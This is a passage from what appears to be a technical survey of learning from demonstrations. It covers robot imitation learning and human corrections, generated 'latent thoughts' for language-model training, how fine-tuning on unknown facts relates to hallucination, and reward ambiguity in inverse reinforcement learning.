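This is a large improvement, but it doesn't measure the value of recording head movement, because the robot demonstrations for both policies included it. The new policy also had the extra training data, past camera frames, and a training exercise in estimating the camera's position. Past frames alone helped on the drawer task but hurt on the backpack task. Adding the camera-position exercise improved performance on all five tasks compared with past frames alone.

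A simpler precaution is to show the operator only the robot's camera images, as *GazeAct* does. This prevents the operator from reacting to a light outside the picture, but it can make the demonstrations worse. For a task like inserting the hidden plug, where Xu and colleagues gave operators a side view, it would probably be better to record that view and give it to the policy too than to take it away from the operator.

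## What does human writing leave out about the reasoning behind it?

Language models usually lack a record of what the writer was thinking. Most of the text they learn from is finished work, such as a proof, a court opinion or an answer to a question, and it rarely includes the failed attempts, checks and background knowledge behind it.

Take a typical competition problem: two consecutive perfect squares differ by 35, so what is the larger one? A finished solution might read:

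> Let the squares be n² and (n+1)². Then 2n + 1 = 35, so n = 17 and the larger square is 324.

The author may have started with 36 and 1, which differ by 35, and dropped them because 6 and 1 are not consecutive. Small cases (4 − 1 = 3, 9 − 4 = 5, 16 − 9 = 7) might then have shown a pattern that made an equation seem worth trying. The author also had to know that (n+1)² equals n² + 2n + 1, and probably checked at the end that 324 − 289 = 35. A model trained on the solution practices writing the equation but not finding it.

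### Reconstructing the missing thoughts

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a text $X$ as the compressed result of a hidden thought $Z$:

$$p(Z,X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z).$$

Ordinary training on text models only $p(X)$, the probability of the text. To model the thoughts behind the text as well, the researchers needed examples of those thoughts, so they had a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, generate them. Software split web pages about mathematics into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, GPT-4o-mini wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that could lead to it from the preceding text.

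The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the chunks and thoughts together. They randomly placed each thought either before its chunk, which taught the model to think and then write, or after it, which taught the model to infer a thought from finished text. Special markers separated the thoughts from the text.

The table gives scores on competition problems (MATH) and grade-school word problems (GSM8K). Each model trained on up to 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). All but the second started from the same 480 million tokens of human writing.

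| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of new text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Text rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text plus separate thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding thoughts helped more than adding about 16 times as much human text. GPT-4o-mini has far more mathematical knowledge than TinyLlama, and its thoughts transfer some of it. But GPT-4o-mini also generated the versions in the third row, so access to a stronger model doesn't by itself explain the last 6 points on MATH.

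### How a model selects its own thoughts

The team also tested whether TinyLlama could improve with less help. It first trained on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then wrote its own for a larger collection. For each chunk it generated four candidates, and software gave each one a weight:

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

The top of the fraction is large when a thought is plausible in itself and makes the text easy to predict. The bottom is the probability that the model proposes that thought after seeing the text. Dividing by it keeps a thought from being favored just because the model proposes it often.

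Suppose the text is "2n + 1 = 35", and one candidate thought is an expansion of (n+1)² while another is only a remark that the problem needs algebra. With made-up probabilities, the first might get a weight of 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.06, and the second 0.1 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.02. The software picks one at random in proportion to the weights, so the expansion has a three in four chance. A new model then trains on the selected thoughts and writes the next set.

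MATH scores rose for three rounds and beat those of models trained with the same amount of computation on the original text alone. Choosing among more candidates, up to eight, also helped. GSM8K scores fell over the rounds unless the model got extra training on similar problems, but they stayed above those of the models trained only on the original text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

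These experiments used one small model and mostly mathematics. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports consistent gains from a similar method across several model sizes and with up to 100 billion training tokens.

### Does it work outside mathematics?

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, tried the idea on law as well as science. They took 150,000 excerpts from US court documents and 150,000 from web pages on mathematics, science and computing. Their base model was Gemma2-9B, and a version of the same model tuned to follow instructions wrote the thoughts, so they did not come from a larger model. They tested the results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects.

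| Training data | All questions | Science and math | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 65.8% | 64.0% | 41.3% |
| Law text | 66.7% | 66.2% | 44.6% |
| Law text plus thoughts | 68.1% | 68.3% | 52.5% |
| Science text | 67.3% | 67.0% | 43.9% |
| Science text plus thoughts | 69.1% | 69.4% | 51.8% |

Adding thoughts to the training text raised overall scores by 1.4 points for law and 1.8 for science, compared with training on the same text alone. On the questions that another model, GPT-4o, had rated hardest, the gain was 7.9 points for both. Training on thoughts about legal texts also improved science and math scores, which suggests that the model learned something about reasoning in general.

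Some of the gain may come from the test format. Each question followed two worked examples with marked thoughts, and only the models trained on thoughts had those markers in their training data. The format mattered for TinyLlama, whose MATH score fell from 25.4% to 20.3% when it had to reason outside its markers.

### Are these the author's thoughts?

Two of Ishibashi and colleagues' printed examples give reason for doubt. In one, a math text states a rule about nested number systems, and its whole proof is "This is immediate from the definitions." For example, √2 solves an equation with rational coefficients, so it also solves one with real coefficients, because every rational number is real. The generated thought restates the definitions, but its first argument is equivalent to saying that every rational number is complex, which doesn't establish the point. It gives the right reason later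 and ends with the decision to call the proof trivial. The model had already been shown the finished proof, so it could write the thought to reach that ending.

The other example is a court's explanation of why it will remove price information from a decision. In the generated thought, the writer checks a protective order for exceptions and doesn't think there are any. The model had only the excerpt, which doesn't reproduce the order, so it described a check it could not have made.

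To be selected, a thought only has to help predict the text. If the writer could have reached the two lines in the squares problem by algebra or by trying cases, the text gives no evidence about which they used, and more solutions like it wouldn't either. Drawing more candidate thoughts doesn't help, because with enough of them the selection settles on thoughts that are likely under the model given the text, and these may differ from what the writer thought.

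The higher scores therefore show that the generated thoughts are useful for training, but not that they match the original reasoning. Neither team compared the thoughts with a record of what an author was thinking, such as rough drafts or a recording of someone thinking aloud.

This may not matter for solving problems, since any valid route to 324 works, and a model can also find its own routes by practicing on problems with checkable answers. It matters more if the aim is to learn how judges decide. If an opinion leaves out the consideration that settled the case, a generated thought may supply a conventional legal argument instead.

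### When the writer knows facts that the model doesn't

Written answers also omit how the writer knows what they assert. Suppose someone asks for a short biography of an obscure architect, and the writer looks her up and says she was born in 1931. A model trained on this answer that has never encountered her can memorize the year, but it can also learn to put an exact year in a biography whether or not it knows the right one. As in the two-box problem, the writer's confidence came from knowledge that the learner lacks.

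The first careful test came from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a model each question 170 times, with varied prompts, and called a fact unknown if no answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did, it made more mistakes on other questions. The relationship was close to a straight line:

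$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half costs about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% after long training.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" reduced wrong answers from 57% of all test questions to about 22%, but it also reduced right answers from 43% to 36%. These results are from the model's best point, when it answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right.

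### Does the model learn to guess, or does it forget?

That study used one model and could not explain why the mistakes increased. The model might have learned to answer whether or not it had the relevant information, or training on new facts might have damaged its memory of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training models to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes.

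The places with realistic names and the places with codes for names were equally unknown to the model, so if the training mainly taught guessing, both should have done similar harm. After training on 10,000 new facts, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew fell by 10.3 points when the new places had realistic names and by 2.1 when they had codes. With a million new facts, it fell by 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes. The researchers attribute the difference to the network representing similar names in similar ways, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece.

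In a separate test with real facts, half of which the model didn't know, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on old facts by about 15 points. Penalizing the model for drifting from the outputs of an earlier copy of itself reduced the drop to about 2 points, and it still learned nearly all the new facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of new and known facts matters too. They used invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. When every training example of one type, such as the universities, was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did considerable harm if the training set had no known facts of the same type. Adding some known facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

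This is strong evidence that forgetting causes many of the errors, but these tests mostly cover facts that the model used to know. They are much weaker evidence of whether it will invent an answer about someone it has never encountered. Fine-tuning can't be the only cause of such invented answers. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and found that the models made overconfident predictions about unfamiliar people as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals.

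### Teaching only what the model already knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect on longer answers written by volunteers. Software split each answer into claims, and a second model turned each factual claim into five questions. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a correct answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. About 21% of the factual claims did not meet this standard, so imitating even everyday answers would require this model to assert many things it could not reliably recall.

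The researchers then built three training sets with the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and the sets differed only in which factual claims the answers kept. After training, the researchers asked each model for 500 biographies.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported share of claims | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
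| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but the first refused far more often. This is probably because its training answers never asserted anything it didn't know, so a lack of knowledge reliably went with a refusal. The other two models also trained on confident answers that relied on facts they didn't know. The result fits the idea that such answers teach a model to assert things without knowing them. But the evidence comes from one model and one dataset, and the answers in the 0% set were also shorter.

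Training on more answers of the same kind did not help. For a model trained on a much larger standard collection, 34.4% of biographical claims were supported, compared with 36.0% for one trained on the original volunteer answers. The figure was 34.0% when the untrained model's own answers replaced the human ones, probably because the model's answers contained its mistakes.

Removing the unknown claims from the volunteer answers raised the figure to 56.2%. It also halved the number of supported claims and led the model to refuse to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. In another test, the model refused 30 of 541 ordinary instructions, mostly for creative writing. The rewritten answers suit only the model whose knowledge Becker and colleagues tested, so the researchers had to prepare a separate set for the second model they trained.

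## Which situations do good demonstrations never show?

A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so a recording of good driving contains almost no examples of returning to it. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University faced this problem around 1990 with ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van from camera images and a person's steering. Whenever the network made a small error, the van moved toward the edge of the road, where the network had no example to follow.

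Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but swerving on a real road is dangerous, and the network would also learn to swerve unless someone paused the recording until the driver began to steer back. Instead, he used software to shift and rotate each camera image so that it showed the road from 14 other positions, and to calculate the steering that would bring the van back from each one.

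This works for a road because simple geometry gives both the new view and the right response. There is no similar formula for what a jammed plug looks like or how to free it. For most robot tasks, examples of such problems and how to fix them have to come from a person or from the robot's own attempts.

### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and a cloned policy has a chance $\varepsilon$ of making a mistake at each step while it remains in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. Each of the $T$ steps has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being the first mistake, and that mistake ruins at most $T$ steps, so

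$$\text{expected mistaken steps} \le T \times \varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2.$$

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistaken steps, which is the whole task, so it guarantees nothing. If every action after the first mistake is wrong, the average is about 37 mistaken steps, because some attempts contain no mistake and others go wrong late.

How quickly mistakes grow with task length matters more than their exact number. At an error rate of 0.01%, the same calculation gives about 0.5 mistaken steps in a 100-step task and 2 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the mistakes.

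Now suppose the learner also trains in the situations it reaches itself, and its error rate there is $\varepsilon$ too. Let $\mu$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. The bound becomes

$$\text{expected mistaken steps} \le \mu\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

If the expert can recover from any mistake with one extra step, $\mu$ is 1 and the bound is $1 \times 0.01 \times 100 = 1$. But if a wrong move can knock the power strip out of reach, $\mu$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound returns to 100.

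*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states the assumptions behind these bounds, which ignore constant factors. The expert must always take the same action in the same situation, and the policy must be able to represent the expert's behavior. The lower bound also requires an expert who can give the right action in any situation the learner reaches.

### Does the damage always grow this way?

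The classic calculation keeps the error rate fixed as the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more actions to learn from. Foster and colleagues analyzed behavior cloning with the logarithmic formula from the first section. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed to keep the policy from departing from the expert does not grow with task length, if the expert is consistent and the policy uses the same network at every step.

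For example, if 500 demonstrations reduce the chance of any departure to 5%, a 100-step task loses at most 5 steps on average and a 200-step task at most 10. Doubling the task's length therefore doubles the maximum average loss rather than quadrupling it. Without further assumptions, access to an expert who corrects the learner doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

The researchers found the same pattern with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where longer tasks didn't increase the gap between learner and expert. The expert in both tests was a trained program. A person may be less consistent, passing a lamp on the left one day and on the right the next. When experts vary their actions, the gap can still grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues also expect corrections to help in practice for reasons that worst-case bounds don't capture.

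The calculations above count each action as right or wrong, but a robot's action is usually a set of continuous numbers that never exactly match the teacher's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error of 0.1 millimeters that grew by 5% at each step would reach 13 millimeters after 100 steps and 1.7 meters after 200.

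This can happen even when the effects of a disturbance die out quickly and the expert moves smoothly. The result applies to every method that learns only from expert recordings and produces a smooth policy with one fixed action for each situation. It doesn't apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*), or to some policies that choose actions partly at random. Many current robot policies have one or both features, which helps explain why cloning often works better than one might expect from the theorem. The result also doesn't apply if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations.

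### Adding the missing situations

A team can capture a wider range of situations by disturbing the robot during the demonstration. In DART, a method published by Michael Laskey and colleagues in 2017, software adds random noise to the teacher's commands, and the teacher corrects the robot's course. The recording keeps the teacher's original commands instead of the noisy ones, so the policy learns the recovery without learning the error. An awkward control interface can produce some of this variety by accident, but the recording then includes the commands that led the robot off course.

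Noise can be used before anyone has trained a policy, but it mainly produces small deviations. Pushing the gripper a few millimeters sideways won't show the policy what to do after it has picked up the charger by its cable.

With DAgger, introduced in the section on hidden causes, the team instead asks the expert what to do in situations that the policy itself has reached. The team adds the answers to the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process with the new policy. Keeping the earlier data lets the policy train on the ordinary route as well as the recoveries. If the expert is a program, it can answer thousands of these questions, but most people can't easily give the right motor command for a robot they aren't controlling.

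In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble, then hands back control. The robot records how the person recovered from a mistake that the policy made. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used such takeovers at Physical Intelligence but found that they were not enough. Takeovers interrupt the task, vary in quality even among skilled operators, and don't teach the robot to work faster.

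### What a correction leaves out

Suppose the robot is carrying the plug toward a glass of water, and the operator takes over and moves the plug to the right. The recording shows the movement but not the reason. The operator may have wanted to avoid the glass, line up the prongs or use a different socket.

The recording also doesn't show when the trouble began. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), the company's own summary of the work, uses the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds coffee in an espresso machine. A robot that picks one up at the wrong angle may not struggle until it tries to insert it. If the operator takes over at that point, the recording shows how to rescue a bad insertion but doesn't mark the earlier grasp as the mistake.

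In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) ask the operator to explain the takeover in words. Their software also saves the moments before the takeover as evidence of what was going wrong. A model that processes images and text then turns the explanation into a small program. For "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", the program could check whether the robot is placing the mug and calculate a penalty for tilting it.

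The software tests each program against the recording. If the penalty isn't higher before the takeover than during the correction, the model has to revise the program. When the robot later gets into a similar situation, its policy proposes several movements, and the software chooses the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

In a simulated task with a coffee mug, this method succeeded in 84% of 25 new arrangements after eight corrections. Fine-tuning the same policy on corrections reached 28%, although the paper gives conflicting figures for how many corrections that took. The simulator predicted the result of each proposed movement, an advantage a real robot lacks. On real robots, with a simpler way of predicting movement, the method completed 61.0% of the task stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

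The explanations can only describe visible positions and shapes, so the programs can't express "you pushed too hard". The saved period before the takeover is also short, so it may not include a bad grasp that happened well before the takeover. To find such a mistake, the learner needs to connect each action with how the attempt turned out.

### Using failed attempts

Teleoperators drop objects and miss grasps, but teams usually discard those recordings because behavior cloning would copy the failures. Discarding them can hide which approach works better. Suppose operators grip a plug by its body in 10 attempts and succeed 9 times, and grip it by the cable in 30 attempts and succeed 12 times. The successful recordings contain more cable grips than body grips, even though the body grip works 90% of the time and the cable grip only 40%.

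*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner on recordings of both successful and failed attempts. The planner estimates the chance that each possible next stage, such as "pick up the spoon", will lead to success before an irreversible failure. It compares several plans and chooses the one with the best chance, and a separate part of the system carries out the movements.

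The reported improvements in success are consistent. But the system plans before the robot starts moving, so an unexpected slip can leave the plan out of date. The example failures also come from operators, who may fail in different ways from the policy. Letting the policy practice provides examples of its own failures.

### How π∗0.6 learns from practice

Amin and colleagues combined demonstrations, corrections and practice to train π∗0.6, a successor to the π0.5 model from earlier sections. They first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one task. The robot then attempted that task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator ready to take over. People marked each attempt a success or a failure.

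That mark covers a whole attempt, which may last several minutes. To judge individual actions, the researchers trained a second network, called a *value function*, to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Its output, $V$, is the negative of that number, with very low values for attempts that are likely to fail. Software then compares the estimate at step $t$ with the estimate 50 steps later:

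$$A_t = V_{t+50} - V_t - 50.$$

The result is the *advantage* of what the robot did at step $t$. If the network expects 400 more steps before a grasp and 300 after it, the advantage is $-300 + 400 - 50 = 50$, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of expectations. If a crooked grasp raises the estimate to 450, the advantage is $-450 + 400 - 50 = -100$. The grasp can therefore get a bad score before the portafilter jams, provided that the value function has learned to recognize crooked grasps. (The real system rescales these values for each task.)

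On most tasks, the software labeled about 40% of the robot's own actions "positive" and the rest "negative". It labeled every human correction "positive", on the assumption that experts correct well. The policy then learned to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "positive" label. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without repeating their mistakes.

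The table compares the final policies with the versions fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it also rises when the robot works faster.

| Task | Attempts alone | Attempts with corrections | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of 2 rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
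| Make espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble boxes | 600 in each of 2 rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and labeling |

Success was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. More practice didn't always help immediately. The throughput for boxes fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

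The size of the gain in espresso success is unclear. Physical Intelligence reports that the success rate more than doubled, which means it started below 50%. The paper reports that failures fell by about half, which would put the starting point near 80% if the final rate was about 90%. Both report that throughput more than doubled.

The T-shirt results are the best evidence that practice itself helps, because that training used no corrections. Operators found it hard to correct a robot that was already working at nearly their own speed. For espresso and boxes, the researchers didn't train separate policies with corrections alone or practice alone, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

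In another test, they used the method to stop the robot from making one error, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this improvement came from practice without corrections, but the appendix lists hundreds of corrections in the training data.

Practice still required a lot of human work, since people marked the results, reset the scene and took over when necessary. The robot also explored mainly by randomly varying its existing behavior, so a robot practicing this way is unlikely to make a successful espresso if the demonstrations never lead to one.

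### Which parts of a correction should the robot follow?

Labeling every correction "positive" treats all its parts as equally good. An operator aligning a charger may always turn one joint by the same amount but move another differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot depart from the correction more freely where such corrections vary.

They start with a fine-tuned π0.5 model and keep it fixed. A smaller network learns to adjust its actions through reinforcement learning. Whenever an operator takes over, the system saves both the action that π0.5 proposed and the operator's replacement. Another network learns to predict the replacement, $h$, and how much such corrections vary, $\sigma$, for each of the $D$ numbers in an action. Training then pushes the adjusted action $a$ to satisfy

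$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{(a_d-h_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2} \le 0.3.$$

In the phone-charging task, corrections to the most variable joint varied about three times as much as corrections to the most consistent joint. The formula squares the variation, so the same departure from the correction counts about nine times as much for the most consistent joint.

The researchers compared BEE with two other methods that also build on π0.5. RLT uses corrections but doesn't account for how much they vary, and DSRL uses no corrections. Every method had 90 attempts at each real task and 45 at the simulated one. The table shows success rates over 60 test trials.

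| Task | Before | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Align a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

BEE also needed less help than RLT. Operators controlled the robot for 30.5% of the training steps on average, compared with 49.0% for RLT.

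The snack task gives the clearest evidence for BEE because it covers the full task and the original policy never succeeded, whereas the charger and cloth scores cover only the final, delicate stage. RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much data, so some of BEE's advantage is in learning speed.

Simply imitating corrections can make a policy worse. When Zhao and colleagues trained the charger policy with DAgger, its success rate fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. That result comes from a small number of attempts at one task, so it doesn't show that DAgger usually makes policies worse. But a version of BEE that learned directly from the raw corrections also did much worse than the full method on the snack task.

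BEE measures whether corrections resemble each other, not whether different people agree. The researchers leave training with several operators to future work. They also note that the estimates of variation are less reliable where there are few corrections, as is likely for rare mistakes.

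## Can a teacher's goal be inferred from behavior or choices?

The robot π∗0.6 could learn from practice because people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to work without such marks, by finding a reward function that would explain the teacher's behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000, but economists were already studying nearly the same problem in the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

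A goal can be useful where a copied action would fail. If someone moves the power strip, a robot that copies "move the plug 10 centimeters left" will miss the socket, but one with the right reward function can find a new movement. The largest published application of goal inference that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

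That success required only a reward function that ranks routes well, not the travelers' exact one. The exact function usually can't be determined, even with unlimited data.

### Three rewards for the same behavior

Suppose a plug can be on the table, in the gripper or in the socket, and the task ends when it reaches the socket. The teacher always picks up the plug and puts it in the socket. The table below lists three possible reward functions.

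| Action | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plug on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick it up | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Keep holding it | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Put it back down | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Plug it in | 1 | 0 | −9 |

Later rewards count for less. Here each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a factor called the *discount* and written γ.

Under reward A, the teacher's behavior earns 0.9 points and any behavior that never plugs in the charger earns 0. Under reward B, every behavior earns 0, so every behavior is optimal, including the teacher's and leaving the plug on the table forever. Developers can rule out reward B by requiring that the teacher's behavior earn more than the alternatives.

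Reward C is harder to rule out because every behavior that starts at the table has the same total under C as under A. C seems to punish plugging in the charger, but the teacher's behavior still earns 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 points, as it does under A. Picking up the plug and putting it down earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Holding it forever also earns 0, because the penalties add up to 9 and cancel the 9 points for picking it up.

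### Potential shaping

Reward C comes from reward A by *potential shaping*, which gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In this example, the potential is 10 when the plug is in the gripper and 0 otherwise. Picking up the plug therefore earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and plugging it in earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9.

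Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the potential of the starting situation remains. The robot's actions can't change where it started, so shaping adds the same amount to every behavior and leaves the best one unchanged. (The potential must be 0 where the task ends.)

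A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about their goal than one who never does, because how often they make each mistake shows how bad it is. But as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, these frequencies depend only on the differences in value between the actions available in a situation. Shaping the reward changes all those values by the same amount, so the frequencies can't reveal whether the reward has been shaped.

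The reward function has five numbers, one for each option the teacher has: two when the plug is on the table and three when it is in the gripper. Since the frequencies in each situation add up to 100%, the teacher's choices provide only three independent numbers, one for the table and two for the gripper. The missing two correspond to the potentials of the table and the gripper, and further demonstrations only measure the same three frequencies more precisely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the problem itself, so a better algorithm can't remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, where rewards for cases that the teacher never reaches also remain unknown.

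### When does the ambiguity matter?

Not every use of a reward function requires the exact one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a teacher with reward $R$ would produce if collection never stopped, and let $g(R)$ be what the developers want to compute from the reward. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of rewards,

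$$f(R_1)=f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

The data determine $g$ only if any two rewards they can't separate give the same $g$. Rewards A and C do so if $g$ is the best policy for the same table and plug, but not if $g$ is the reward for plugging in the charger, which is 1 in one case and −9 in the other.

A *noisily rational* teacher chooses better actions more often, with odds that depend on the difference in value, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Skalse and colleagues work out, for each kind of data, which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds results on when demonstrations are enough to rank all policies from best to worst.

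| Unlimited data | What can still vary in the reward | Finds the best policy? | Ranks all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Usually not |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential shaping; shifts between an action's possible outcomes that keep its average | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes | Yes |
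| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Potential shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards for unreachable moves | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of short clips | At least the scale, and in some environments much more | Not always | Not always |

Optimal demonstrations may not show how a teacher ranks the other options, which matters when the best one is unavailable. For example, a teacher who always uses the left socket never shows whether using the right socket is better than leaving the plug on the floor, so the robot may not know what to do if the left socket breaks.

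A teacher's error-free comparisons of two clips can be less informative than comparisons with some mistakes, because error-free comparisons show only which clip is better, while the rate of mistakes also shows by how much. This advantage depends on knowing exactly how the teacher's mistakes arise.

The table assumes that the teacher follows the chosen model, that the robot works in the environment where it learned, and that the teacher discounts the future by the same factor at every step. Many people don't discount this way. Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behavior of such teachers doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

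### How a harmless difference becomes harmful

Suppose the plug gets greasy, and half of the robot's attempts to pick it up leave it on the table. The developers attached each reward to an action, so every attempt still earns 0 points under A and 9 under C, whether or not it succeeds. The robot keeps trying until it has the plug, then either plugs it in or puts it down and starts again.

| Behavior | Total under A | Total under C |
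|---|---|---|
| Pick up the plug and plug it in | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Pick up the plug, put it down and repeat forever | 0 | 31.0 |

The robot plugs in the charger under reward A but never does under reward C. A failed attempt under reward C earns 9 points without putting the plug in the gripper, so the later penalties no longer cancel the gain.

The developers could attach rewards to outcomes instead, with 9 points for a successful pickup and 0 for a miss. Potential shaping would then be harmless again. But the demonstrations contained no misses, so they don't determine what a miss should earn. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards depend on outcomes and the chances of those outcomes change, a reward that fits the original data perfectly can give the affected actions any average value.

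Some methods try to learn the reward and the potential separately. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. A policy trained by an imitation method called GAIL failed completely. With a reward learned by Fu's method, AIRL, the robot developed a new crawling gait. However, AIRL's mathematical guarantee holds only when actions have predictable results and the reward depends only on the situation.

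### Was it a goal or a mistake?

So far, the teacher's mistakes have followed a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behavior reveals without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the result,

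$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy $\pi$, so even an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly can't infer the reward from it alone. Each row below fits a teacher who always plugs in the charger.

| How the teacher chooses | What the teacher wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | The plug in the socket |
| Takes the worst action | The plug out of the socket |
| Follows a fixed routine regardless of the goal | Nothing |
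| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To perform exactly these actions |

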